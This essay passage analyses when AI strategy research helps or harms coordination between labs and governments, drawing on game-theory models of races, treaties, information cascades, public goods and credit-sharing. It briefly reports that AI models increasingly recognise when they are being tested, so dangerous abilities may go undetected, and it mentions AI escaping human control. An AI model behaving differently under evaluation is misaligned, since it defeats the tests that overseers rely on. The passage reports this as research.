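Bengio and colleagues want to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The second edition is narrower than the first, leaving out bias, copyright, privacy and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

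The process behind the International AI Safety Report should be good at creating common knowledge of the evidence. Each government on the panel can see which others nominated someone, and can assume that those governments have at least heard of the main findings. But Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A government that reads it therefore learns what its rivals have had the chance to read, but not what they believe or will do.

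The report also makes no policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to take part, but it means the report gives them nothing specific to coordinate on. In the two-lab example, a report like this might convince both labs of the risk without making either expect the other to adopt.

There is little evidence that the report has aligned governments. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is not on the second edition's list of panel members. Bengio has confirmed that the country commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. Even the two ministers who wrote forewords had different priorities. Britain's Kanishka Narayan hoped that shared understanding would build trust and encourage people to adopt AI, while India's Ashwini Vaishnaw emphasised fair access to computing power and data.

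Governments have also continued to diverge since publication. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a series of meetings in 2026, including a United Nations dialogue in Geneva that had its own scientific panel and report. After the labs' statements in September, policymakers struggled to agree on how to respond, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

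Some policies have moved in a common direction. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable systems in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions are starting to turn such practices into law. But nobody knows what would have happened without their report. An agreement would be better evidence of the report's influence if its negotiators said they had relied on the report to settle a disputed fact. The report could also help make a later agreement possible, but it would be too early to see that effect.

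### Whether AI risk has a threshold

The experiments suggest that research could help most by finding a precise threshold that everyone wants to avoid crossing. AI risk probably has no such threshold. In Gan's model, danger rises smoothly as systems become more capable, and every month of extra speed adds some risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume a threshold, but it moves as safety research advances, and the firms in their model always know where it is. Neither model is evidence about which assumption is right.

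Particular dangers may have thresholds, such as the point at which an AI system can guide a novice through making a biological weapon or can escape human control. Researchers would have to find these thresholds by testing, and Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and dangerous abilities may go undetected. Several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such results give companies a reason for caution, but they are far too imprecise to locate a threshold to within a few per cent.

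Governments and companies could also coordinate on a threshold they set themselves, for example by agreeing to stop if a system passes a certain test. But crossing such a threshold does not itself cause a disaster, so a company may be tempted to go slightly past it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted science to determine their threshold because a political one would not be credible.

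By the formula for the dividing line, a larger loss makes cooperation possible despite more uncertainty. If the players had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the limit would have been 158 chips, and cooperation could have been stable even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. An AI catastrophe might be large enough to have the same effect. But a company counts mainly its own losses, and someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the catastrophe is possible will treat a loss of €150 as a loss of €15. So evidence that raised people's estimate of the average loss could matter a great deal, even though the spread of possible losses made little difference in the experiments.

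Better evidence may also arrive too late. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the best way to learn where a threshold lies is to get closer to it, and by then there may be no time to stop. Research could also show that the threshold is far away, and parties that had held back because they were uncertain might then stop doing so.

If researchers cannot locate a threshold, they can study other ways of turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Barrett and Dannenberg give two examples from environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so each country wanted to join as long as enough others did. The MARPOL treaty reduced oil pollution from tankers through technical standards that became more valuable to each country as more countries adopted them. An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's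 approach by denying advanced chips to companies that refuse inspections. This would work only if each chip-making country expected the others to enforce it.

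## When shared information leaves a group worse off

Public research can help several parties act together, but it can also end cooperation that depended on none of them having the information. Free information never hurts someone deciding alone, because they can always ignore it, but a lab that ignores a report still has to deal with rivals who have read it.

### News that arrives before the insurance

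In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that early news can prevent people from insuring one another. Suppose one farmer will harvest 49 tonnes of grain in a wet year and 1 tonne in a dry year, a neighbour will harvest the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally likely. Both farmers dislike risk, so let each one's satisfaction be the square root of the tonnes they end up with. If they agree in advance to split their combined harvest equally, each gets 25 tonnes whatever the weather, and a satisfaction of 5.

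Now suppose a reliable forecast comes out before they have agreed. Whoever expects 49 tonnes has no reason to share, so one farmer ends up with a satisfaction of 7 and the other with 1. Before the forecast comes out, each farmer's expected satisfaction is therefore 4, which is 1 less than if they had agreed to share. The forecast's spillover to each farmer is −1, even though it was free and correct.

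A farmer who got the forecast secretly could refuse to pool in good years and agree to pool in bad ones. That farmer could expect 6, while the unsuspecting neighbour could expect only 3. The forecast has a decision value of 1 for the farmer who buys it, although the two farmers together lose 1, so a sponsor who counted only decision value would pay for it.

The harm disappears if the farmers sign a contract before the forecast. Even without a contract, the forecast is worth having if they can use it to grow enough extra grain. If the farmer facing a bad year could plant a hardier crop and harvest 16 tonnes instead of 1, each could expect 5.5, which is more than they could expect from pooling without a forecast.

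Two AI labs might agree to share the profits of advanced AI while neither knows which will win. A convincing forecast of the winner would make that agreement harder to reach. A study of how to avoid accidents is less likely to do this harm, because either lab could use it.

### Learning about damage before joining a treaty

Some scholars argue that countries agree on environmental treaties more easily before they know who will win or lose. Others think countries will cooperate only after scientists have settled most of the facts. In *Learning and international environmental agreements*, Kolstad and Ulph (2008) found that learning usually lowers the total payoff from a treaty, even when every country faces the same damage.

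In the ten-country version of their model, each country either pollutes or abates. A country that pollutes gains 1 but reduces every country's payoff, including its own, by *g*. Suppose *g* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6.

1. A country acting alone pollutes, because it gains 1 and itself loses only 0.3 or 0.6. The ten together would do better if all abated, because each country's pollution costs the group 3 or 6.
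2. Treaty members do whatever is best for the members as a group. If there are *n* of them, they abate only when *n* × *g* is at least 1.
3. Countries leave any treaty that is larger than it needs to be. If the other members will keep abating, a country that leaves gains 1 and loses only *g*. Once the treaty has just enough members, nobody leaves, because the others would then start polluting too.

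The stable number of members is therefore the smallest whole number that is at least 1/*g*. Four countries join when *g* is 0.3 and two when it is 0.6, so the treaty is smallest when pollution does the most damage. Countries that never learn *g* act on its average value, 0.45, so three join. When *n* countries abate, the total payoff is (10 − *n*) × (1 − 10*g*).

| When countries learn *g* | Members if damage is low | Members if damage is high | Expected total payoff |
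|---|---|---|---|
| After all their decisions | 3 | 3 | −24.5 |
| Before deciding whether to join | 4 | 2 | −26 |
| After joining, before deciding whether to pollute | 2, who pollute | 2, who abate | −30 |

If countries learn the level of damage before joining, the treaty still has three members on average, but it has four when damage is low and two when damage is high. When damage is low, the fourth country abates, and the group gains 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2. When damage is high, the third country pollutes, and the group loses 10 × 0.6 − 1 = 5. The two cases are equally likely, so the group loses 1.5 on average.

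The outcome is even worse when countries learn how high the damage is after joining the treaty. If damage is low, members abate only if there are at least four of them. But each member of a four-country treaty would rather leave, because the other three would still abate if damage turned out to be high. The treaty therefore shrinks to two members. Kolstad and Ulph find that a larger and better treaty can also be stable in this case, but only if low damage is likely enough.

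The result is somewhat fragile because it requires low, average and high damage to produce treaties of three different sizes. If *g* were 0.32 or 0.70, two countries would join at both the average and the higher value, and learning before joining would raise the expected total from −32.8 to −30.6. Countries in the model also cannot abate more when they learn that damage is high, so the information is of little direct use to them. Kolstad and Ulph intended the model to explain incentives rather than to predict what treaties will achieve.

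### Paying the losers

In an earlier model by Na and Shin (1998), three countries were unsure which of them would benefit most from a treaty. All three joined if they stayed unsure, but at least one stayed out if they found out first. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, extended this model to any number of countries and concluded that the case against learning needs qualifying. The results for learning were less negative when countries were unsure about the total benefit or the costs of abating than when they were unsure who would benefit. Finus and Pintassilgo also propose a system of payments that reduces the harm from learning and can make it beneficial.

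Payments between companies can save an agreement that shared information would otherwise block. Suppose that under a joint safety standard one AI company would gain 5 and another would lose 1, and each thinks it is equally likely to be either one. Each expects to gain 2, so both agree. If a study reveals which company would lose before they agree, that company refuses, and they miss a joint gain of 4. But if the winner pays the loser 2, the winner still gains 3 and the loser gains 1. Both would then agree despite the study, provided the loser trusts the winner to pay.

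If a laggard in a technology race agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, the leader could also share other technical discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* analyses such pacts. Whether one can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

### Knowing how close a rival is

Knowing the size of the gap between rivals can be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so when *e* is 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

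Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety if the rival is close behind. When capabilities are private, a team cuts safety only if its own capability is low, and such a team wins only if the other team's capability is also low. As μ grows, the chance that both capabilities are low falls faster than the chance that they are close. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of at least 2, the risk is 4/(3μ²) with private information and 1/μ − 1/(3μ²) with public information.

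Public information is safer in the fourth row, where enmity is low and differences in capability are small, so even in this model secrecy about rivals is not always best. The safest case, in which teams do not even know their own capability, is hard to arrange. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it in 2013, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

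The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, the probability that state 1 wins is

exp(m · k₁) / [exp(m · k₁) + exp(m · k₂)]

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 73% chance of winning when *m* is 2 and a 95% chance when *m* is 6. In the paper's illustration, public information about capabilities is safer than private information until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. Below that point, public information helps mostly by showing rivals that they are too far apart for cutting corners to be worthwhile.

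Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while researchers are still looking for something that works, and to rise once they know how to proceed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending far more to move quickly. If AI companies now know fairly well how extra computing power improves their systems, a public ranking of the leaders may be more dangerous than it was a decade ago.

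The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss suggest that either openness or secrecy can speed up a race. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, a close second, revived its delayed satellite programme and launched its own four months later. In the missile race, the Soviet Union exaggerated its progress but kept the facts secret. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built rapidly. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets only four. Better information might have prevented some of that build-up. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and at least one fits poorly, because Emery-Xu and colleagues count South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a case with a small gap even though South Africa was far behind the superpowers.

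The states and teams in these models choose their safety level only once. Transparency looks better when firms can watch each other and respond. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms push a dangerous technology further when their information about each other is out of date, because they stay too optimistic about the profits from continuing. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. A single leak showing that two labs are level may therefore be more dangerous than regular inspections that would reveal the same fact.

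### Safety warnings as news of progress

A warning about an AI system can also show rivals how advanced its developer is. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

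Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that has proof of a danger and can warn the public. A warning helps defenders but may lead a rival to speed up. In the paper's numerical example, the defenders' response lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. The warning therefore lowers the risk overall if the chance that the rival speeds up is below 3/4.

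The chance that a rival speeds up after a lab's warning depends partly on how much the lab gains by warning. With a moderate outside reward, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, and warnings lower the risk overall. With a large enough reward, the rival speeds up after every warning, and warnings raise the risk. The rewards prompt more warnings from labs that have made real progress, which gives rivals more reason to try to catch up.

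A confidential channel to defenders helps a great deal, even if it protects slightly less well than a public warning. In the example with the moderate reward, adding this channel cuts the rival's response to public warnings from 61% to 8% and makes the overall reduction in risk more than six times as large. If rivals often chased public warnings, advanced labs would report confidentially instead. Public warnings would then come mostly from labs with no lead, so rivals would gain little by chasing them.

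Ding also proves that if a lab's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings lower the risk on average. If they didn't, the lab would not be willing to provoke a rival by warning. This offers little reassurance about strategy researchers who publish news of a lab's progress, since they may gain attention and do not lose customers if a rival catches up.

There is little direct evidence of how rivals react. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has reported that it began work on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Leading labs can evidently react quickly to news much vaguer than a published report.

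### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Anthropic cited this danger when it redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

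METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports these figures and adds that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

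The redactions may have kept useful methods from rivals, but they could not hide that AI was making research faster. Scripps News reported the doubling in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) on the day METR published it. A rival could treat that figure as a reason to invest more in automating its own research. But Mowshowitz says the figure matched what OpenAI and Anthropic had already been saying, so the leading labs probably learned little from it. He also says it led many other people to expect faster progress. If he is right on both points, publishing the conclusion informed outsiders without helping rivals much.

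The redactions also prevent sceptics of the doubling from checking the strongest evidence for it, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position, so outsiders cannot easily judge its stated reason for the redactions. METR partly addressed this by listing important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and he suggested that Congress demand the full version. A government agency that could read all of it in confidence could check the conclusion without revealing the redacted information to other labs.

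### Copying earlier decisions

Information can also mislead a group that is not competing at all. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch show how sensible people can copy one another into a mistake. (This is David Hirshleifer, Jack's son.)

Suppose funders decide, one after another, whether to back a proposal that is equally likely to help or harm. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier funders did but not why. The first funder follows their own evidence. If the second funder's evidence agrees with the first funder's choice, they make the same choice. Otherwise, they toss a coin. If both back the proposal, the third should back it whatever their own evidence suggests. Every later funder is in the same position, so private evidence stops affecting the result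 from the third funder on.

A run of copying like this is called a cascade. In this example, about 25% of cascades lead to the wrong answer, however many funders take part. If 11 funders shared their evidence and followed the majority, they would be wrong 8% of the time.

A public report can leave most funders worse off. Suppose funders decide one after another, and a report that is right 71% of the time comes out before the first decision. The report is slightly more reliable than any one funder's evidence, so they all follow it and are right 71% of the time. Without it, the third funder would have been right 74% of the time, and later ones up to 75%. The report helps the first two funders slightly but hurts the rest, because it stops them from learning from each other's choices.

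Funders can remedy this by publishing their evidence as well as their decisions. Cascades are also easy to break, because people in a cascade know that it may rest on very little evidence. A new study that is clearly better than any one person's evidence can make them reconsider.

### Giving a public report too much weight

People may rely too heavily on a public report even when they all decide at once, as Morris and Shin showed in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, everyone has some private information and sees the same public report. Each person wants to choose an action close to both the truth and what others choose. The public report is a better guide than private information to what others will do, so people give it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

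Let α be the precision of the report and β the precision of each person's private information, where precision is one divided by the variance of the errors. Let *r* be how much people care about matching others, from 0 to 1. The weight they put on the report is

α / [α + (1 − r) · β]

Suppose *r* is 0.75 and the report is a tenth as precise as private information. Based on its precision, the report should get 9% of the weight, but the group gives it 29%. The table scales the average squared error so that it equals 1 without a report.

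| Precision of the report, relative to private information | Error if people care only about the truth | Error if *r* is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | **1.33** |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model favours transparency in most realistic cases. Publishing a report is always better than publishing nothing if the report is at least as precise as people's private information. Making a report slightly more precise does harm only if *r* is above 0.5 and the report is less than an eighth as precise as private information. Svensson was thinking of central banks, which usually know at least as much about the economy as a typical trader. An outside report on AI may easily be more precise than what a minister knows but much less precise than what lab employees know about their own systems.

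Angeletos and Pavan offer a different reply in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (2007). Morris and Shin assume that society gains nothing when people match each other's actions. When coordination is valuable in itself, as it is for the two labs that each gain if both adopt a safeguard, the extra attention people give to a public report can be beneficial.

### Researchers who share every result

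The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar problem in computer simulations of scientists who share all their evidence. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), simulated scientists choose between a familiar method and a new one, without knowing that the new one is slightly better. Each uses whichever method looks better so far and reports the results to their contacts. Groups in which everyone hears from everyone settle on an answer faster, but more often settle on the wrong one.

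When all the scientists share their results, a run of bad luck with the new method reaches everyone. If they all drop it, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. When each scientist hears from only a few others, some are likely to keep testing it. Zollman later compared this with the history of stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

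*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) replies that the effect appears only when learning is hard, meaning that the group is small, each round produces few results and the methods differ only slightly. Otherwise, sharing everything is faster and about as reliable. AI strategy may be one of the hard cases, since few people work on it and evidence comes slowly. But limiting communication also delays the answer, and the delay could matter more than the gain in reliability if governments have to decide soon.

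Funders can keep neglected ideas alive without restricting communication. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found that scientists with strong initial opinions also keep testing unpopular methods. But if they hold strong opinions and communicate little, the group may never agree. An AI strategy funder could let everyone read everything and still pay one team to pursue a view that most others have dropped.

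### Deciding in advance whether to publish

Before publishing a finding, a sponsor can ask what readers could do with it. Readers can act usefully on a finding about how to prevent an accident, while predicting which company or country will win mostly changes what those companies or countries will agree to. If they are negotiating, the sponsor should consider delaying publication until they have signed an agreement, or proposing payments to whoever would lose.

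A rough calculation can help a sponsor decide whether to publish when a rival might respond. Suppose a report on automated AI research has a 20% chance of leading governments to adopt a safeguard that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. It also has a 5% chance of leading a lab to speed up, which would raise the risk by 2 points. In expectation, publishing lowers the risk by 0.2 points and raises it by 0.1, for a net reduction of 0.1 points. If the technical details raised the chance of a speed-up to 30%, the expected harm would be 0.6 points, and publishing would be a mistake unless the sponsor removed those details. The calculation should count only the effects that publishing adds, so a fact that every leading lab already knows does little harm in a public report.

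These probabilities are guesses, and a sponsor who wants attention will tend to guess in favour of publishing. Someone who gains nothing from publication should therefore estimate them too. That person should take particular care with findings that show two rivals are nearly level, especially if a small lead would decide the race and neither can verify what the other does next.

If a report does not affect a race, the main question is whether it is more reliable than the judgement it will replace. A sponsor could ask several intended readers for their own estimates before they see the report. If the readers know more than the researchers, the sponsor should publish those estimates and the reasons for them alongside the report, so that later readers do not mistake one opinion for many.

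If the arguments for and against publishing are still closely balanced, the sponsor can begin with a confidential briefing for people who can reduce the danger. This leaves the option of publishing later, whereas publication cannot be undone once rivals have read the research. Waiting also does harm if an important decision is near, so the sponsor should set a date to reconsider.

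## Research as a public good

Once a sponsor has published a study, an extra reader costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from other readers. Economists call such a good non-rivalrous. A good is non-excludable if nobody can stop non-payers from using it, and a good with both properties is a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as the standard example and counts scientific ideas as another. Whether a good is excludable can change with technology and law. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to the radio for free, but digital broadcasters can shut out people who do not pay.

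The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) explained why private firms pay for too little research. Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that information is hard to sell because any buyer can copy it cheaply and pass it on. Buyers also can't tell what a finding is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free.

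Charging for research would waste some of its value, even if the seller could enforce the price. Suppose a seller charges 1 for the study that is right 80% of the time. A funder with a credence of 0.75 would gain only 0.5 from reading it, so they would not buy it. That gain would be lost even though another copy would cost nothing to make.

Arrow expected the shortage to be worst for basic research, which is useful mainly as an input to other research. For example, a forecast of how soon AI will automate AI research can inform later studies of regulation, treaties and grant-making, but the people who will write those studies may not yet know that they will need it. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson adds that inventors often fail to imagine the path a technology will take, let alone give it a probability. Any estimate of a basic finding's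 value to society will therefore leave out some of its uses.

### Ten funders and one study

A private good is worth producing if one buyer values it at more than it costs. A public good serves everyone at once, so the test uses the sum of their gains. This is Samuelson's condition, after the economist Paul Samuelson. If a study costs *C* and is worth v₁ to the first user, v₂ to the second and so on, it is worth funding when

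v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > C

Suppose ten funders are each deciding on a separate grant, with the payoffs of the first example and a credence of 0.6 that the proposal helps. The study is worth 2 to each funder, or 20 in total. If it costs 5, they should commission it, for a net gain of 15. But a funder who paid for it alone would lose 3, so no one commissions it.

If all ten funders split the cost equally, each would pay 0.5 and be 1.5 better off. Three funders could also cover the full cost of 5 themselves, each paying about 1.67 for a study worth 2 to them. If one of the three dropped out, the study would not happen, because the other two would not pay 2.5 each. But every funder would rather be one of the seven who get the study for nothing, and if they all wait for three others to come forward, the study goes unfunded.

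The sum of 20 is meaningful because the ten funders have the same beliefs and none loses when another gains. If one of them opposed what the others would do with the finding and stood to lose 25, the total would be negative, and the study would fail the test even if somebody offered to pay for it.

In experiments, people free-ride less than this reasoning predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a typical experiment in which ten students each get €10 and privately decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone puts in everything, each ends up with €20, but a student who puts in nothing while the others put in everything ends up with €28. Total contributions usually reach 40% to 60% of the amount that would be best for the group. They fall when the students play repeatedly and rise when the students can talk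 face to face. A group of funders would therefore probably pay for some shared research, but less than they should.

### Waiting for others to experiment

Research usually takes many attempts, and each disappointing result makes the next attempt less attractive. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, modelled several parties who face the same uncertain option and can learn from one another's attempts. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, simplified the problem enough to solve it exactly. One of their examples is a group of oil companies that can drill at a familiar site or explore a new one, which is either richer or barren. The companies all grow more pessimistic about the new site until a single discovery proves that it is rich, and then they all move there.

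Let *s* be the yearly payoff from the old site, *g* the average yearly payoff from a rich new site, λ the yearly rate of discoveries there for a company exploring full time, and *r* the rate at which companies discount the future. If *N* companies cooperate, they should stop exploring once their credence that the site is rich falls to

p*_N = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs], where μ = r/λ

Take a rich site that is worth twice the old one and yields a discovery every ten years on average, and companies that discount the future by 10% a year and start with a credence of 0.6. The formulas then give these results:

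| | One company alone | Ten companies, each for itself | Ten companies cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence at which exploration stops | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Company-years of exploration if nobody finds oil | 11 | 11 | 28 |
| Chance of missing a rich site | 33% | 33% | 6% |

The middle column assumes that all ten companies follow the same strategy and respond only to their shared credence. Together they explore no more than one company would alone, even though a discovery would benefit ten times as many companies. At the credence where a cooperating group would stop, a little more exploration would benefit the group as much as it costs. But the company that explores pays the whole cost and gets a tenth of the benefit, so it stops much earlier.

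The ten companies also explore more slowly. At a credence of 0.4, a company on its own would still explore full time, but each of the ten spends only about 1.5% of its effort on exploration, so together they explore about 15% as much as one company alone.

Taking turns helps companies explore. Keller and colleagues find that companies explore faster when they share the burden more evenly. If they swap roles often enough, in ever smaller steps, no company ever has to be the last to explore, so together they can reach nearly the ideal amount of exploration, though they still take too long to get there.

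### When one party's work encourages another's

A party may also experiment more because it expects others to follow. Experimenting now leads others to experiment sooner, and the first party can learn from their results. Bolton and Harris call this the encouragement effect.

The funder with a credence of 0.9 gains nothing from the study that is right 80% of the time if no other research follows. But suppose an unfavourable finding would surprise a second funder enough that it would pay for another study of the same quality. If that study were unfavourable too, the first funder's credence would fall to 0.36 and it would decline the proposal. The prospect of a follow-up therefore gives the first study a small value, 0.28, to the first funder.

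The oil companies have no such incentive because a company can make its rivals more willing to explore only by finding oil, which settles the question and leaves it nothing to learn from them. AI strategy research seldom settles a question, so one group's work is more likely to encourage useful work by others.

Other models also make free-riding look less inevitable. In *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li 2021), exploration creates public knowledge, but using that knowledge brings private benefits. Innovators who learn from one another reach better innovations sooner, which gives them more reason to explore and can greatly reduce free-riding. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady 2022) traces much of the inefficiency to the assumption that players respond only to their current beliefs. When players can also respond to how others have behaved, fully efficient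 outcomes are possible if payoffs fluctuate continuously rather than arriving only in rare lumps. Funders who know one another and expect to work together for years can do this, for example by refusing to share the cost with someone who never pays.

Keeping results private can lead to more experiments. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) studies two players who see each other's choices but not each other's results. A player who keeps experimenting may have succeeded, or may be hiding failures so that the other player will carry on. Since neither can tell, both continue longer than they would if results were public. When neither player randomises and nothing succeeds, they run at least the socially ideal number of experiments and at most twice as many. But the players can only guess each other's results from behaviour, and some of the extra experiments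 may be wasted, so secrecy is not necessarily the better policy.

### Dividing the credit

When a gain depends on two contributors, each can claim all of it. Suppose a research group writes a study and an adviser gets a minister to act on it, which produces a gain of 40. The adviser would have had nothing to show the minister without the study, and the minister would not have read it without the adviser, so the group and the adviser can each claim the full 40.

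*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) defines a contributor's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with that contributor minus its value without them. The years of credit in Rethink Priorities' model are based on the same kind of comparison. Here, the counterfactual impact is 40 for the group and 40 for the adviser.

Double counting can lead to bad decisions as well as exaggerated annual reports. If the group and the adviser each spent 25, each could claim to have produced 40 for 25. Together they spent 50 to produce 40, so they should not have done the project.

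The Shapley value divides the total among the contributors without counting anything twice. It credits each contributor with what they add when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Whichever joins first, the group or the adviser, adds 0, and the other adds 40. Each therefore gets 20, which is less than the 25 it spent.

The shares need not be equal. If the study would have produced a gain of 10 without the adviser, the group adds either 10 or 40, for an average of 25, and the adviser adds either 30 or 0, for an average of 15. In general, with *n* contributors and v(S) for what a set *S* of them could achieve without the rest, contributor *i* gets

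φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of contributors in it. If the ten funders agreed to pay for their study only if all ten took part, each could claim the full 20 as its counterfactual impact, for a total of 200. The Shapley value gives each of them 2.

Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the research's total value. If two groups were each ready to write the same study and either version would have been enough, each group's counterfactual impact is zero. The Shapley value splits the credit equally between them.

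Using Shapley values to choose what to fund next can lead to bad choices. Suppose one funder is certain to pay for a study worth 12, and a study worth 5 has no backer. A second funder who helped pay for the first study would get a Shapley value of 6, because either funder could have paid for it alone. That is more than the 5 the second funder would get for backing the neglected study, even though their contribution to the first study would achieve nothing.

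Shapley values can also lead a funder to turn down a joint study it should finish, when the other funder has already paid its share. Suppose two funders can each pay half the cost of a joint study worth 15, or each pay for a smaller study worth 10. The Shapley value of joining is 7.5, so both choose the smaller studies. That is the right choice if neither has committed, because the smaller studies are worth 20 together. But if one has already paid its half and can't get it back, the other should finish the joint study and gain 15 instead of 10, even though its Shapley value is still 7.5. A funder can avoid this mistake by treating the earlier payment as fixed, but it is then calculating its counterfactual impact.

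*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends the Shapley value as the right approach when donors cooperate. The Shapley value helps reveal when several donors are claiming the same benefit. But two funders making a joint decision can compare the totals of 15 and 20 directly, without dividing either between them.

The division also depends on whom the calculation includes. If the minister counts as a third necessary contributor to the gain of 40, everyone's share falls from 20 to about 13. With ten contributors, there are 1,023 possible combinations to value, and nobody will have observed more than a few. The Shapley value is therefore most useful for splitting a prize or judging past work, where a rough but consistent division may be good enough. A funder choosing the next grant should instead estimate what will happen with and without the money.

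### Who should pay

Joint funding is the simplest remedy for the ten funders. Each could promise to pay 0.5 on condition that all the others do. Nobody could then free-ride by refusing to sign, because a single refusal would block the study. But a funder with a credence of 0.9 might refuse simply because the study is worth nothing to them, not because they hope to free-ride. Requiring only eight signatures would remove that veto, but each funder might then hope to be one of the two who don't pay.

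Asking funders to pay according to their gains gives them a reason to understate those gains. The Groves–Clarke mechanism, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, removes this reason. Each funder states its net gain, which is its gain after paying an equal share of the cost. In this example, the net gain is 1.5. If the stated net gains add up to zero or more, the study goes ahead, and each funder receives a payment equal to the sum of what all the others stated. Telling the truth is then in every funder's interest. But each funder would receive 13.5, so the organiser would have to pay out 135 in total for a study that costs 5. Other versions avoid these payments but waste resources in other ways.

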